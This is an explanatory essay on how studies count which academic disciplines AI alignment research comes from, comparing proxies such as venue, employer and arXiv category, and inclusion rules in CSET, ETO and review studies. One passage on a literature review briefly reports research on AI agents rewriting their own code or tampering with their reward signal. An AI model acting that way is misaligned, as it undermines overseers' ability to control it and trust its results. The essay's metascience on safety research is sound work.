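# Which academic disciplines AI alignment research comes from: the bibliometric and survey evidence

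## What it means to ask which discipline alignment research comes from

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. For example, some researchers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and others study how a person could check the work of a system that knows more than they do. Many people consider alignment research part of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Few studies have tried to measure whether that is right. Most of the available figures are for something related, such as how many papers appeared at a certain conference or how many authors worked at a certain company, and their usefulness depends on how closely they match the question.

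Two related terms, AI safety and AI ethics, complicate any count of alignment research. AI safety is the broader term, for work on preventing unintended harm from AI, and many studies count it instead of alignment. AI ethics is work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms that AI systems do to people now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that "safety" should cover every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include much of AI ethics. They also give evidence that safety researchers who would probably accept this broad definition often don't apply it, and treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. So two people can agree on what AI safety means and still classify the same papers differently. Some definitions also assume an answer to the disciplinary question. For example, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,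 a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls AI safety an area of machine learning research.

Alignment research began largely outside machine learning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published much of his thinking online. Both worried about what a machine far more intelligent than people might do. The turning point was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which recast the worry as one about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a designer did not intend. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their running example was an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quicker route, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. They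 sorted such failures into five research problems and proposed experiments for each. In their view, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had worked at "a more philosophical level" and paid little attention to modern machine learning.

That story is a little too simple. Amodei and colleagues themselves reviewed a large machine-learning literature on robustness and safe exploration that already existed in 2016, and Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace safety and ethics together to older work in safety engineering, technology ethics and the social study of technology. The information scientist Björn Hammarfelt reports in his encyclopedia article *Discipline* that academic fields commonly date their beginning to a single publication or conference, because a shared history helps give them an identity. The story is also a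 history of ideas, and a change of vocabulary in 2016 doesn't show how many philosophers left the subject or how many machine-learning researchers joined it.

### What counts as a discipline

Sociologists of science use "discipline" more narrowly than the everyday sense of a subject. Hammarfelt quotes Stephen Turner's definition, in which a discipline consists largely of people who hold degrees with the same name and work in departments that award that degree and exchange students with one another. Richard Whitley describes disciplines as units of labour market control. Others add a size requirement, which physics easily meets but astronomy may not, since most universities don't have a separate astronomy department.

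Alignment research would fail these tests. It is a field that draws its people and methods from disciplines. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "field" and "discipline" interchangeably, but invite readers who think a discipline needs its own departments to read "discipline" as "field" throughout. Here, "discipline" means an academic field with its own training, departments, journals and methods, which is roughly what people mean when they ask which discipline alignment research comes from.

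This can mislead anyone who counts papers. Hammarfelt (2018), in *What is a discipline?*, read a volume of *Scientometrics*, a leading journal of bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations). He found that authors switched from "subject category", a label that a database attaches to journals, to "discipline" without explanation, which obscures the fact that they studied a set of documents in a database. He also observes that disciplines seem to matter less in fields where much of the research happens outside universities. This makes alignment research harder to classify, since work done at companies can't be counted by academic department.

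### Five things a study can count

Researchers can't observe discipline directly, so they count proxies for it. The five common proxies are where a paper appears, where its authors work, what they trained in, what the paper cites, and how the authors describe themselves.

A woman with a doctorate in social psychology works at an AI company. She and two computer scientists at a university write a paper on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with whatever its user seems to believe, and present it at a machine-learning conference. Of the paper's 40 references, 24 are to machine-learning papers, 12 to psychology and 4 to human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In a survey, she gives her field as "AI alignment", while one co-author gives "machine learning" and the other "human–computer interaction".

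| What a study counts | What it records for this paper |
|---|---|
| Where the paper appears | Machine learning |
| Where the authors work | Two in computer science, one at a company |
| What the authors trained in | Two in computer science, one in psychology |
| What the paper cites | 60% machine learning, 30% psychology, 10% human–computer interaction |
| How the authors describe themselves | One alignment, one machine learning, one human–computer interaction |

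The paper can correctly be counted as one-third psychology by its authors' training, 30 per cent psychology by its references, or not psychology at all by its venue, employer or self-description.

Venue is the easiest of these to collect, but it shows the audience a paper is meant for, not the training behind it. The psychologist may have picked the conference because the people who build language models go there, whether or not she has ever taken a course in machine learning. Studies of interdisciplinary work have nevertheless often assumed that an article belongs to the discipline of its journal.

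It is hard to infer an author's discipline from their employer. Studies usually use a university author's department as a proxy, but Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018), in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, question its validity because one department may hold people from several disciplines. The company author has no department, so a study can file her under "industry", which is not a discipline, assign her to computer science because of what her employer makes, or leave her out. If she is left out, the paper is counted as wholly the work of computer scientists.

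Training is closest to the ordinary sense of where someone "comes from", but papers don't list their authors' degrees. Abramo and colleagues could work with authors' fields only because Italy requires every professor to belong to exactly one of 370 official fields. They know of no similar rule outside Norway, and no such register covers alignment researchers. A researcher's degree may also differ from their current discipline. Pizzo, McCright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating a novel measure of scientists’ disciplinary affiliation*, surveyed 4,113 tenured and tenure-track science professors at 83 American research universities, and 16.6 per cent reported a current discipline different from that of their doctorate, according to Rice University's *New measure captures how scientists’ identities shift across academic disciplines*. The figure is probably higher in a young field that recruits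 from other fields, and in companies that don't hire by department, though that is a guess.

A reference list shows which literatures the authors drew on, or at least thought they ought to acknowledge. These can differ from the authors' own fields. For example, when Amodei and colleagues discussed systems that meet unfamiliar data, they drew on econometrics, where researchers had spent decades on methods that still work when a model is only partly right. A count of employers would miss that influence. Across 43,667 publications by Italian academics, Abramo and colleagues found that reference lists were generally more diverse when the authors came from more fields. They also found noticeable exceptions among individual papers, so references are a poor substitute for data on authors when the set is small.

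How researchers describe themselves depends on the options a survey gives them. Bo and colleagues asked safety and ethics researchers to choose a primary area from technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative, none of which is a discipline. Our psychologist might tick "technical" because of where she works or "sociotechnical" because of what she studies. Pizzo and colleagues recommend using self-identity together with other indicators, namely the researcher's doctorate, department, professional association, usual journals and the opinion of peers.

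None of the five proxies is the one true measure of discipline. *Exploring Disciplinarity* (Sugimoto, Weingart and Ni, 2011) distinguishes several conceptions of a discipline, including a community of researchers, an established way of communicating findings, a set of institutions and a system for training newcomers. Venue best fits the view of a discipline as a way of communicating, employer fits the view of it as a set of institutions, and doctorate fits the view of it as a training system. A study that picks one proxy also picks one of these conceptions, even if unintentionally.

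### What "machine learning dominates" could mean

In the simplest sense, alignment research comes from a discipline if that discipline accounts for a large share of it. If 70 of 100 alignment papers appear at machine-learning conferences, machine learning dominates by venue. This kind of claim is the easiest to check but also the easiest to overstate, because the 70 per cent depends on which 100 papers were counted and on using venue as the proxy for discipline. Another proxy could give a different figure for the same papers.

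Someone might instead mean that the field has little variety. Suppose one collection holds 60 machine-learning papers and 40 on computer vision, a closely related field. Another holds 60 machine-learning papers and ten each from psychology, law, philosophy and economics. Machine learning has the same share of both, but few people would call them equally narrow. Andrew Stirling, whose scheme Abramo and colleagues apply to reference lists, splits diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). The mixed collection has more variety, with five categories to two, and more disparity, but less balance. Abramo and colleagues compute balance as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. This gives the computer-science collection 0.9 and the mixed one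 0.6, because the mixed one has a single large category and four small ones. An unqualified claim that a field is "more diverse" may therefore depend on which component its author computed.

A discipline can control a field without supplying most of its people. Hammarfelt finds that the most ambitious definitions of a discipline all centre on organisation, especially control over degrees, publication channels and jobs. Whoever has that control over alignment research strongly influences which questions count as good and which methods count as acceptable. Bo and colleagues offer human–computer interaction as a precedent. It grew out of computer science and engineering and later adopted theory from cognitive science and phenomenology, but its researchers still often sideline or misinterpret qualitative methods, which Bo and colleagues attribute to the field's technical origins. Counting the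 disciplines involved would probably have shown that the field had broadened, but not that technical approaches still had higher standing.

A discipline's control over which questions researchers ask may be even harder to see. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design and training of a system went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of their problems to real cases and looks for the aspects that such frameworks handle badly. If a hospital uses a sound diagnostic system on the wrong patients, the failure has no obvious place in a scheme that covers only faulty objectives and faulty training. Author counts can't show that machine learning controls alignment research in this way. A study would need evidence about who reviews papers, awards grants and hires, and what they turn down.

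### Why people count

The question matters partly because of influence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with, and which researchers governments and journalists treat as experts. If public decisions about AI rely on the advice of alignment researchers, it matters whether those researchers all have the same training, whatever the quality of their work.

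People also disagree about which skills the problem needs. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, started from a plan to train AI systems on people's answers about what they want. People are biased and often ill-informed, so whether such a plan works depends partly on human psychology, which only experiments on people can reveal. Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play the part of the AI systems, with no machine learning involved. They did not think a machine-learning background was enough to run these experiments, so they wanted psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists, political scientists and others with experience of rigorous experimental design. They wrote in OpenAI's announcement that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers for the work.

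Four years later, the same company took nearly the opposite position. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to align systems much smarter than people, described the task as "fundamentally a machine learning problem", and invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. OpenAI argued that people will not be able to supervise such systems reliably, so researchers must build AI systems that help to evaluate other AI systems and automate the search for dangerous behaviour. Building these tools is work for machine-learning engineers. OpenAI said it was also consulting interdisciplinary experts, but on related "sociotechnical problems" outside the new team's main task.

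Both arguments start from the weakness of human supervision, and they differ less than their slogans suggest. Irving and Askell write most about debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Debate is also one of the best-known proposals for the AI-assisted supervision that OpenAI wanted to build. Irving and Askell suspected that it would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, so they wanted to study the judges and left the learning algorithms to others. Someone who expects training to be the hard part would think a field with few psychologists is sensibly staffed, while Irving and Askell would see a shortage. Only experiments with debate itself, not a count of psychologists, would show who is right about the judge.

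## How the choice of papers decides the result

The inclusion rule, which sets which papers are counted, can determine the disciplinary result before the counting starts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a study posted on an online forum, used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety papers. Classified by venue, all 2,328 are machine-learning papers, because the study covered only machine-learning conferences. The study says it examines how safety fits into wider AI research, not the safety field as a whole. But a reader who saw only its breakdown by topic, which lists 657 papers on interpretability (research on the inner workings of AI models) and 26 on policy and governance, could easily mistake it for a description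 of the whole field.

Most inclusion rules affect the result in ways that are harder to see. Researchers counting alignment papers across all of science usually find them with keywords, citation clusters or hand-picked lists, and each method produces a different kind of error.

### Keywords, clusters and hand-picked lists

A keyword search misses papers that discuss the subject without using the search terms, and it returns papers on other subjects that happen to use them. Biologists, for example, use "alignment" to describe matching up DNA sequences. Researchers measure these errors with precision, the share of the papers found that are relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant papers that the search found.

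Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made an early attempt to measure the field with keywords. They wrote a query for each of 13 topics and adjusted it in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were on topic. They then ran the same queries in two other databases, covering papers from 1985 to 2019. The 90 per cent figure measures precision. They report no figure for recall, which is much harder to check because it requires knowing about papers the search missed. They also dropped some topics, such as verifying that a system behaves as specified, because no query was precise enough. A keyword count can therefore omit a topic because its vocabulary is ambiguous, however many people work on it.

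The wording of the queries also affected which papers counted as technical. Juric and colleagues treated "value alignment" as a technical topic, but their query for it matched only papers whose database record contained the word "ethics". It would miss an engineer's paper on training methods that never mentioned ethics. The query for AI ethics included "friendly AI", "superintelligence" together with "risk", and "existential risk" together with "AI", so Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence would count as ethics, although most people would now call it AI safety.

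I would not put much weight on the contrast between the technical safety and AI ethics journals that Juric and colleagues found, which suggests a large technical field with a small philosophical part. The top three journals for technical safety were *Expert Systems with Applications* with 249 articles, *IEEE Access* with 237 and *Neurocomputing* with 200. For AI ethics, *AI and Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology* led with 32 articles each.

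The most common keywords in the collection included fuzzy systems (929 papers) and genetic algorithms (738), older computing techniques that play little part in alignment research. They are probably so common because the interpretability query matched any paper that mentioned artificial intelligence and called something "interpretable". The ranking also covers only journals, while 48 per cent of the documents were conference papers. Juric and colleagues warn that their queries may over- or underestimate parts of the field, and that they did not read every paper.

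Citation clustering groups papers by who cites whom rather than by vocabulary, so a paper with unusual wording can still be grouped with related work if it cites the same literature. However, the method can also put a safety paper in a cluster that is mostly about another topic. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) gives the example of a safety paper that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The paper may fall into a cluster that is mostly about ordinary reinforcement learning, and a study that keeps only safety clusters will then miss it.

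This error probably leads to an undercount of researchers from disciplines other than machine learning. A legal scholar's paper on AI safety that cites mainly legal scholarship is likely to be grouped with law papers, while a machine-learning paper that cites the usual safety papers will be placed in a safety cluster. Clusters are therefore good at finding people who draw on the existing safety literature, but worse at finding those who bring another literature to the same problem.

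Clusters also change as new papers appear. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rebuilt its map of clusters before it published Toner and Acharya's study, and the clusters they describe no longer exist in their original form. The map now groups papers by the similarity of their text as well as by citations, according to the *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on research.

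People who pick papers by hand can tell a paper on AI safety from one that merely uses the word "robust". But they can only pick papers they know about, and they disagree about borderline cases. ETO's *Documentation* of its article database reports that two people independently labelled 256 articles as relevant or not relevant to AI safety. They used the same written definition and agreed on 75 per cent of the articles. People from different institutions, with no shared definition, would probably agree less often.

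Some hand-made lists don't use the paper as their unit. *Methodology*, a page that accompanies a review of AI safety work up to November 2025, explains that the compilers sort work into "research agendas". An agenda may be based on similar methods, similar aims or social ties between researchers, and the same work can appear under several agendas, so adding up the entries would count some work more than once. Other researchers select venues instead, as Roytburg and Miller did with twelve conferences, and the choice of venues then largely determines which papers are included.

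### The CSET cluster study

Toner and Acharya combined all three methods to see how safety research was emerging within machine-learning research. They looked at robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work well but fail in certain circumstances. In reward learning, a system learns its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designer.

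The search began with keywords from three documents that summarised recent progress in AI safety. The list included "adversarial example", "safe exploration", "inverse reinforcement learning", "corrigibility" and "AI alignment". It left out "distributional shift", the problem of a system encountering data unlike its training data, because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning.

Next, Toner and Acharya looked for clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers contained one of the keywords and at least 50 per cent were AI papers, which gave them 42. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each cluster and threw out those on subjects such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. They then took a random sample of papers from each of the 13 and estimated the share that was relevant to safety, with a margin of about ten percentage points.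 They dropped every cluster with an estimate below 40 per cent, leaving eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 92% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 84% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 63–72% |
| AI risks and futures (outside the main count) | 1 | 1,268 | 41% |

The percentages in the table are weighted by cluster size. At the last step, the study dropped five clusters, all from the search for interpretability research. It lost roughly 530 relevant papers as a result, while the eight clusters it kept contained about 2,500 irrelevant ones.

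Much of this collection is only loosely related to alignment. One cluster of 4,406 papers, 29 per cent of the total, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a stop sign with small stickers that a computer reads as a speed limit sign. Reward learning, the closest of the three areas to alignment, supplied 27 per cent of the papers, and all three of its clusters were in research on human-robot interaction. Toner and Acharya thought that much of this work was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

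The requirement that half of a cluster's papers be AI papers is the test that matters most for the question of discipline. Toner and Acharya also defined AI safety as mainly technical research, as opposed to legal, political or social research. Together, the test and the definition excluded most work based in philosophy, law or the social sciences before the counting began. The eight clusters consist largely of computer science, as these criteria made likely, and Toner and Acharya don't present this as a discovery. Their rule suited their aim, which was to measure how fast safety topics were growing within AI and in which countries. It would be a mistake to cite their 15,197 papers as evidence that machine learning dominates safety research.

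Toner and Acharya left cluster #54141 out of their count because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. The cluster holds 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI, including philosophical work on superintelligence, some technical safety research, and less relevant papers on futurism and public opinion. They judged 41 per cent of it relevant to safety, just above their 40 per cent cut-off, and described it in an appendix.

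The most cited work in the cluster is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book that predicts machines more intelligent than people within decades. The second is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper by Amodei and colleagues that recast AI safety as a set of machine-learning problems, and the third is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Because its citations group it with the work of philosophers and futurists, *Concrete Problems* is missing from the main count of AI safety research.

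The extra cluster makes up 7.7 per cent of the 16,465 papers in all nine clusters. That figure overstates its weight, because more than half of its papers are not about safety. It contains about 520 of the estimated 13,300 relevant papers, or 4 per cent.

Toner and Acharya report some of the figures behind this calculation inconsistently. The relevant share of cluster #24156, on learning from human behaviour and feedback, is 81 per cent in their main table but 56 per cent in their appendix. For a smaller reward-learning cluster, #78510, it is 62 per cent in one table and 59 in the other. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, because the extra cluster still comes to about 4 per cent with the lower figures. But a gap of 25 points is much wider than the stated margin of error, which suggests some caution about the relevance estimates.

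The true share of safety research that comes from outside machine learning could be lower or higher than 4 per cent. Some of the relevant papers in the extra cluster are technical, so counting them overstates the share. But Toner and Acharya noticed this cluster by chance while exploring the map, and other clusters in law, philosophy or psychology may have failed the same test unnoticed. To find out, someone would have to repeat the search without the 50 per cent test and report which clusters that adds.

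### Why one estimate is under 1 per cent and another is 2

Toner and Acharya also compared their count with AI research as a whole. The clusters in which more than half the papers were AI papers held over 1.9 million papers in total. The eight safety clusters come to 0.8 per cent of that total, and Toner and Acharya concluded that safety may be less than 1 per cent of AI research.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* later counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or about 2 per cent of AI research, more than twice the earlier estimate of 0.8 per cent. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, again about 2 per cent. Safety research did grow over this period, but the two organisations' rules for choosing papers differ too much for the increase between their estimates to show a trend.

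The biggest difference is in what counted as safety. Toner and Acharya searched for three areas and said their list was incomplete. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers any research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, in real-world use. This includes research on unwanted bias, the testing and monitoring of systems in use, user training, and human–computer interaction. ETO made the definition broad to cover most people's idea of the field.

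ETO also judges articles one at a time, so it can count a safety paper in a cluster about something else, while Toner and Acharya had to include or exclude whole clusters. ETO's estimate covers only recent years, whereas Toner and Acharya's clusters include papers from 2000 and 2004, when hardly anyone worked on AI safety under that name. The 2 per cent figure implies a total of about 1.5 million AI articles, fewer than the 1.9 million papers in CSET's AI clusters, so most of the gap comes from the larger number of safety articles.

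The broader definition favors some disciplines over others. ETO first identifies AI articles with models trained on the subject labels of arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, often before peer review. A second model then picks out the safety articles by imitating decisions of ETO's staff. The staff's written definition ordinarily excludes theoretical or normative argument about what fairness or ethics should mean. For instance, an article arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarian ethics to an ethics of duties probably wouldn't count, but an article on how to make a system follow utilitarian values probably would. Public policy research is also "less likely" to qualify. ETO's count therefore has a fair chance of including a psychologist who studies how people use AI systems but is unlikely to include a moral philosopher.

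The definition also excludes research agendas and gives little weight to papers that mainly define questions for future work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might therefore be excluded again, for a different reason, and so might Irving and Askell's call for social scientists. The definition alone can't show how the model classifies either paper, because a statistical model only approximates the decisions it was trained on.

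The model makes mistakes fairly often. ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and tested the model on some of them, finding a precision of 73.1 per cent and a recall of 79.8 per cent. If those rates held for the 30,000 articles, about 21,900 of them would be about safety, and the model would have missed another 5,500 or so. The true total would then be about 27,500, which is close to 30,000 because the two kinds of error largely cancel. But the staff had gathered many of the test articles because they looked relevant to safety, so the rates could be different across all AI research. Errors that cancel in the total can also distort the mix of disciplines, for example if the model wrongly includes computing papers and leaves out psychology papers.

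The total number of AI papers is also uncertain, and changing what counts as AI changes safety's share even if the number of safety papers stays the same. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared several ways of picking out AI papers and recommended the model trained on arXiv labels. The alternatives missed more papers from important AI conferences and made far more errors among the science and engineering papers on arXiv.

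ETO's newest data suggest that safety makes up a somewhat higher share of AI research, a little under 3 per cent. ETO's *AI safety* page for 2019 to 2024 lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation, or 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine over the same years, roughly 10 per cent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. These estimates rely on rounded figures, so they are only a rough check on the 2 per cent figure.

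The conference study defined safety more narrowly than ETO, with separate classes for ethics and fairness and for reliability and explainability. Its figure was still 4.2 per cent, which further complicates the comparison.

| Study | What could count as safety | What it was compared with | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | 1.9 million papers in clusters that are mostly AI | 0.8% |
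| ETO | Articles on a broad range of topics, including bias, 2017–2022 | All AI articles with an English title or abstract | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers on advanced AI and misalignment, 2019–2026 | 55,794 papers at three machine-learning conferences | 4.2% |

The narrower rule gives the larger share partly because it compares safety papers with the output of three conferences rather than with all AI research, most of which appears elsewhere. The study also runs to 2026, when safety papers made up 8.3 per cent of those accepted. All three shares measure how much AI research is about safety, so they don't show which disciplines alignment research comes from. That would require knowing how much safety research comes from AI.

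### A broader picture from peer-reviewed research

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) started from an objection to the idea that AI safety is mainly about preventing a catastrophe caused by future AI systems. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh argues that this idea sidelines the safety engineers who are already fixing today's systems. To test the idea, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed published AI safety research, mostly from peer-reviewed journals and conferences.

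Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science because both cover more than computer science. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI, such as "machine learning" or "frontier AI", a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in the life of an AI system, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers, not counting duplicates. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and following the links between papers.

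They then read the titles and abstracts, and later the full texts, and kept 383 papers, or 14 per cent. They rejected papers that did not focus mainly on AI, did not give a clear need for safe AI algorithms as a motive, or had results that applied only to one narrow use.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers (errors and unusual cases in the data). The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents rewriting their own code or tampering with their reward signal, and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. The most common kind of work was devising and testing an algorithm. About 10 per cent of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. Purely philosophical research was a separate category, which included papers on value alignment and on whether an AI system could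 be a legal person.

From this they concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. Research on controlling an agent under constraints resembles control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine such as an aircraft stable. Work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on attacks resembles cybersecurity. This account of the field's origins differs from the one that runs from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to machine learning. If they are right, any account of where safety research comes from should include engineering alongside computer science and philosophy.

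The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research covers far more than catastrophic risk, but weaker evidence of each topic's share of the research, because the search terms influenced those shares. Engineers and statisticians have long called a method "robust" if it copes with noisy data, so a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noise. Adversarial attacks are the third least common of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight risk types. By comparison, the largest cluster in Toner and Acharya's CSET study, which began with keywords that included "adversarial example", is about adversarial examples.

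The broader picture also shows topics rather than disciplines. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, and the largest of the four groups they found concerned people and society, including themes such as trust and accountability. An engineer can write about trust without any training in social science, so this group doesn't show how many social scientists wrote the papers. Their rules for including papers also favoured technical work, because a sociologist's study of how companies manage AI risks might be excluded for not showing a need for safe algorithms, and a lawyer's study of medical liability might be excluded as too narrow.

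Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh made peer review part of their inclusion rule. They point out that they left out most preprints and all the discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which some safety researchers use as central places to exchange ideas. Many of the people who write on these websites worry about existential risk, so the topic's small place among the 383 papers may partly reflect where those people publish.

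## Where the work appears: arXiv categories, journals and forums

A study that leaves out preprints and forum posts, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review largely did, misses some of the work. Where a work was published also often determines which discipline a study assigns it to. Authors choose an arXiv paper's category from a fixed list, while Scopus gives each document the subject areas of the journal or conference that published it.

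### How arXiv files a paper

An author who submits a paper to arXiv picks a primary category, the one subject class under which arXiv files it. The author can also cross-list the paper to another category whose readers it would interest, and it then appears in that category's listings too. arXiv's help page *Crosslisting articles* warns that more than one or two cross-lists are rarely appropriate, and that authors are unlikely to know whether a cross-list fits unless they read that part of arXiv themselves. A psychologist who follows this advice might not cross-list her paper to machine learning, even if machine-learning researchers would want to read it.

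Volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their field, then check the paper's content and category. They can change its primary category, before or after it goes public, and can add or remove cross-lists. An author who disagrees can appeal, but has to explain how the paper's content applies to the category they asked for, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*. The category therefore reflects a judgement by the author, and sometimes a moderator, about the paper's subject and readers, rather than the author's department or degree.

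Counts by category also depend on how a study treats cross-lists. A paper with machine learning as its primary category and cross-lists in artificial intelligence and in computers and society counts once if the study uses only primary categories, and three times if it uses every listing. Shares that include cross-lists therefore add up to more than 100 per cent. The choice of method could make a large difference for alignment, since artificial intelligence is an obvious cross-list for almost any paper on the subject.

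### Disciplines without a category

As of April 2026, arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* has eight groups: computer science, economics, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, quantitative biology, quantitative finance, and statistics. Computer science has 40 categories and economics has three. Philosophy, psychology, sociology and law have no group.

Some arXiv categories outside computer science partly cover philosophy and the study of behaviour. Physics has a category for the history and philosophy of physics, and another, Physics and Society, that covers the collective behaviour of groups and the quantitative study of social networks. Neurons and Cognition, in quantitative biology, includes behaviour and attention, and a mathematics category includes the philosophy of mathematics. But a philosophy paper on whether an AI system should ever disobey its user would not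 fit easily in any of these.

Computer science has more room for such a paper. Its Computers and Society category (cs.CY) covers computer ethics, public policy on information technology and the legal aspects of computing. Human-Computer Interaction (cs.HC) covers human factors, which is roughly the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their use of machines. Judging by the descriptions in *Category Taxonomy*, alignment papers of different kinds would probably go to these places:

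| Kind of paper | Likely primary category | Group |
|---|---|---|
| An argument about which values an AI system should have | Computers and Society (cs.CY) | Computer science |
| An analysis of who is liable when an AI system does harm | Computers and Society (cs.CY) | Computer science |
| An experiment on how well people can judge a model's answers | Human-Computer Interaction (cs.HC) | Computer science |
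| A way to train language models on people's ratings | Machine Learning (cs.LG) or Computation and Language (cs.CL) | Computer science |
| A theorem about rational choice | Theoretical Economics (econ.TH) | Economics |
| A statistical theory of how systems learn | Machine Learning (stat.ML) | Statistics |

The first three papers would count as computer science even if they were written by a philosopher, a lawyer and a psychologist. A high computer-science share on arXiv therefore partly reflects how papers are filed, and a hundred new alignment papers by philosophers could raise it.

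Researchers from these disciplines may also be missing from arXiv, which can decline papers that don't fit its categories or are written for readers it doesn't serve. Social scientists have their own preprint archive, and arXiv counts leave out papers posted only there. Omitting these papers raises the computer-science share, as does relabelling papers from other disciplines.

Some machine-learning papers are also not labelled "computer science", such as the last paper in the table, which counts as statistics. Control theory, one of the engineering fields that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh linked to AI safety, has a category that arXiv lists under both electrical engineering and computer science, so the field a study assigns these papers to depends on which of the category's two names it uses.

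Within computer science, arXiv's machine-learning category explicitly includes work on robustness, explanation and fairness. These topics make up much of AI safety and AI ethics, so much of both fields counts as machine learning under arXiv's definition. The category is also open to papers that merely apply machine learning to something else. The artificial intelligence category (cs.AI) officially excludes machine learning, language, vision, robotics and multi-agent systems, because each has its own category. Taken literally, these definitions mean that a paper with cs.AI as its primary category is not a machine-learning paper, though authors probably don't observe the boundary that strictly.

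### The 2025 rule on reviews and position papers

In October 2025 arXiv began requiring computer-science review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, to be peer-reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before it will consider them. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. arXiv attributed the change to a surge in submissions, many of them generated with AI, and said that many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies.

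Under the change, authors can still post ordinary research papers without waiting for peer review, including papers on the social effects of technology. 404 Media, a technology news site, corrected an article that had suggested arXiv no longer accepted computer-science papers still under peer review. arXiv also pointed out that reviews and position papers had never been on its official list of accepted content, and that moderators had accepted them at their own discretion.

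The rule could delay or keep out alignment surveys, new research agendas, and arguments about what AI companies or governments should do. A moderator might now ask for proof of peer review before accepting a paper like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The rule probably affects philosophers and lawyers more than machine-learning researchers. An ordinary philosophy paper is an argument for a view, so a moderator trained in computer science could easily mistake it for a position paper, which is unlikely to happen with a paper reporting an experiment on a language model. This is a guess based on the wording of the rule, and the effect could be small if most of these papers are soon accepted by a journal or conference.

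Some authors will post their papers elsewhere. Stanford Libraries reminded the university's computer scientists that they could put preprints in Stanford's own repository and get a permanent identifier immediately. An arXiv count would miss those papers. A comparison of alignment papers from before and after October 2025 should therefore exclude reviews and position papers from both periods. Otherwise, the effect of a change in arXiv's rules could be mistaken for philosophers losing interest in alignment.

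### Subject areas in Scopus

Scopus covers philosophy and the social sciences, so it avoids arXiv's most obvious problem. But it assigns subject areas to sources, such as journals, conference series and book series, and each document takes the areas of its source. A philosopher's article in a computing journal therefore counts as computer science, because the author's field doesn't affect the classification. Many sources have two or more areas, so one article can count several times, and the percentages for all areas can add up to well over 100.

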